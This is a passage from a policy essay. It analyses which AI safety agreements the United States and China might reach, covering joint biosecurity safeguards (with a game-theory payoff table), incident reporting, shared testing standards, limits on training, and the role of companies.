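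Rival countries can agree on safeguards against terrorists because an epidemic that terrorists start in one country can spread to the other. Suppose an attack would cause each country a loss of 1,000, in arbitrary units, and strong safeguards a loss of 5 a year. The chance of an attack is 2 percent a year if either country has weak safeguards, because terrorists can use that country's models. It falls to 0.5 percent if both have strong ones. The table gives the average yearly loss to the country choosing whether to impose strong safeguards.

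| | Other country has safeguards | Other country does not |
|---|---|---|
| Country has safeguards | 10 | 25 |
| Country does not | 20 | 20 |

In the two-company game, a company did better by racing even when its rival paced. Here, a country that expects the other to comply loses 10 by complying and 20 by cheating, so it has no reason to cheat. Its only risk is paying for safeguards that the other side makes useless by cheating. Safeguards cost 5 and joint safeguards save 15, so a country should join if it thinks the chance that the other will comply is above one third. Even modest verification might make it that confident.

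The result depends heavily on the cost of safeguards. If it is 12 instead of 5, each country has to be 80 percent sure that the other will join, and above 15 neither would join. The cost would probably be higher for China than for the United States, because China's leading developers publish their weights and might have to hold some models back. Beliefs about the danger matter as much. A government that thinks the danger is a tenth as large would expect to gain only 1.5 from joint safeguards and wouldn't accept a cost of 5. Good evidence about what models can do in biology could therefore help secure this agreement more than diplomacy could.

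Governments would find it harder to agree on rules about cyberattacks, because a government can direct hackers at its rivals and keep the benefits. The article on AI in cyber operations cites groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that already use AI in their operations. A state that attacks its rivals this way has less interest in stopping the spread of AI hacking tools, although it would still not want criminals to attack its own banks.

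The incident reports have an encouraging precedent. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed, partly because the convention didn't limit anyone's reactors. Reporting AI incidents wouldn't limit anyone's models either. However, nuclear accidents are easier to define than AI incidents, and other countries can detect the radiation if a government doesn't report an accident.

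A ban would also have to cover any country whose developers catch up later. It looks like the easiest agreement to reach, partly because it would not restrict the main competition between the two powers.

### Shared testing standards

Countries could agree only on how to test a model, or also on which results should block its release. Common testing methods are much easier to accept. Kratsios wants governments to share best practices, Bessent wants to exchange testing methods, and Wang wants common standards, so all three could sign a handbook of testing methods.

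A common pass mark would let foreign rules determine which American or Chinese products reach the market, and neither government has accepted that. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Caixin, a Chinese business publication, published his article three days before the date set for the US-China AI dialogue, so the subject is at least open for discussion in China.

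Gong's example of civil aviation shows a compromise. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets worldwide standards, and a country that doesn't follow one has to tell the others, so airlines and passengers know where the rules differ. A similar system for AI could make each country publish which tests it requires and what happens to a model that fails. This would put some pressure on the country with the weakest rules without letting other countries vote to overrule it.

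Tests for the worst dangers are themselves secrets. A good test of whether a model can help make a virus contains some of the knowledge a terrorist would want, and a test of hacking ability shows a rival how strong your best model is. Kyle Chan, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that don't give away sensitive details, but that distrust could hinder even those.

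### Limits on training

Governments are least likely to agree on limits on training, because there are political objections on both sides and the problems of verification are unsolved. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. The Commerce Department has restricted access to advanced chips through data centres abroad, closing one of the routes Anthropic had complained about.

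Xi wants better chips and the United States wants assurance about what China does with them, so the two could conceivably make a trade. But Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and wouldn't mind selling none. TechRadar reported that Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 had dried up as Chinese firms tried to build their own chips, so an offer of such chips is worth less every year.

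| | Ban on AI-made biological weapons, with incident reports | Shared testing standards | Limits on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| American position | Proposed incident notices | Willing to share methods, against a global regulator | Trump rejects a slowdown |
| Chinese position | Agreed to an incident channel | Wants global standards | Advisers and state media are opposed |
| Temptation to cheat | Low if others comply | Moderate, by testing weakly | High |
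| Hardest part | Open weights | Deciding what a failed test leads to | Verification, and China's lag |
| Most likely form in the next few years | Possibly binding | Voluntary | None |

Governments might agree to binding rules, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion. The two governments have agreed to warn each other, but neither has proposed a ban in the talks they have made public. A serious attack or accident could quickly change any of these rows, as Chernobyl did.

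### What company support could change

Companies can help most by sharing information. A government can report an incident only if it knows about it, and the United States has no general federal law requiring developers to disclose when a model has broken into a computer system. A company that wants the US–China channel to work could lobby for such a law now, without waiting for China. Companies also have much of the best evidence about biological risk, which matters because governments that disagree about the size of the danger will probably disagree about how much to give up to prevent it.

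Broad support from industry would probably help a treaty in the Senate, as it did for the chemical weapons treaty. Support from Anthropic and OpenAI would help less than it might appear, because they sell closed models and a ban on AI-made biological weapons would restrict them little. Meta's support would be more persuasive, because the ban might stop it from publishing some of its model weights. If Meta supported the ban anyway, senators would have reason to think the restrictions were acceptable.

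The Chinese developers are in Meta's position but have less freedom to speak. If Zhipu delayed the release of its next weights to run biological tests, as it delayed GLM-5.3 for security tests, and published the results, Beijing would learn how much a testing rule would burden its companies.

American companies can also make agreement harder. Amodei's plan was easy for the Global Times to attack because it combined safety with keeping China behind. A joint proposal from American and Chinese developers, limited to biological weapons and incident reports, would be difficult to describe as containment. Anthropic and Zhipu have already both signed the voluntary commitments at Seoul.
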